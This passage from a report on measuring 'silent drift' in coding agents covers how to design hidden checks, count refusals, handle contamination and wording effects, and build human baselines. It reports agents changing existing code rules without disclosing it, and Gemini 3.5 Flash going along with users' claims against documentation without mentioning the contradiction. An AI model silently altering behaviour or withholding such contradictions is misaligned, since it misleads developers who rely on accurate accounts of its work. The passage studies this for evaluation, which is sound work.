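The checks must also allow for different designs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required particular implementation details, such as a function name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. A request for partial payments should therefore specify how other code will call the new function.

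A language model may be a poor substitute for the expert who approves the checks. GPT-5.6-luna judged 20 of Chen and colleagues' 73 sets of hidden checks too strict. Three people, one of them the study's first author, reviewed 40 of the sets, including 11 that the model had called too strict. None of them agreed with the model about any of those 11, but two found a different set too strict.

### Agents that ask or refuse

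An agent may ask whether it can change the day count, or decline the task. Neither is drift, and asking is often the best response to an unclear rule. In Dhuri's experiment, agents asked a person for a decision in 15 of 504 steps. The team can prepare answers from the rule sheet so the agent can continue.

Refusals should be counted separately because including them in the total makes the drift rate look lower. An agent that refuses 100 of the 200 tasks and drifts silently on 9 has a drift rate of 4.5% across all tasks but 9% across the tasks it attempted.

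### Contamination and wording

If the repository was in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the original code and preserve a rule that it would otherwise have changed. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Private code avoids most of this problem. A team that uses a public program could change some rules in a private copy, then check whether agents' edits move those rules back towards the public version.

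High scores alone don't prove contamination. When Chen and colleagues withheld the release notes, GPT-5.6-luna's first repair was right in 37 of 45 Python tasks, the same number as with the notes. The model may have remembered the changes, but it also solved three of four tasks for a version of SQLite released after the model's likely training cutoff, so it could evidently work out some repairs from the rest of the prompt.

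The request can also reveal what is being tested, as in "Add partial payments, and be careful with dates." Less obvious wording can affect the results too. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, an explicit instruction to edit the code cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate of leaving working code alone from 60.5% to 36.5%. The team should write requests as its developers normally would and settle the wording before the first run. It could test adding "leave existing charges unchanged" as a separate condition.

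Silent drift rates also depend on the tool that runs the model. In *Low-Cost Assays*, users insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's command-line tool and in all six in OpenCode.

### What human developers would score

It's hard to judge a rate of 9% without knowing how often people make the same mistake, and nobody seems to have measured this. The human rate is unlikely to be zero. Developers' patches contain about as much unneeded code as agents' patches, and a developer accidentally made Scrapy ignore a retry limit of 0.

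For a fair comparison, developers would get the same requests, code, visible tests and instructions for the report as the agent, and graders would not know who wrote each patch. Developers who know the system should form a separate group from newcomers, since an agent usually starts with no memory of the project. At two hours per task, 200 tasks would take 400 hours. A sample of 50 would take only 100 hours but give a less precise estimate. If developers introduced silent drift in 4 of 50 tasks, the estimated rate would be 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 3% to 19%.

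If the tasks come from completed changes, the team can get a baseline with less work by running the hidden checks on the patches its developers wrote at the time. It can then see whether the developers reported the differences the checks find. Those patches have already been through review, so the team should compare them with agents' patches that have passed the same review.
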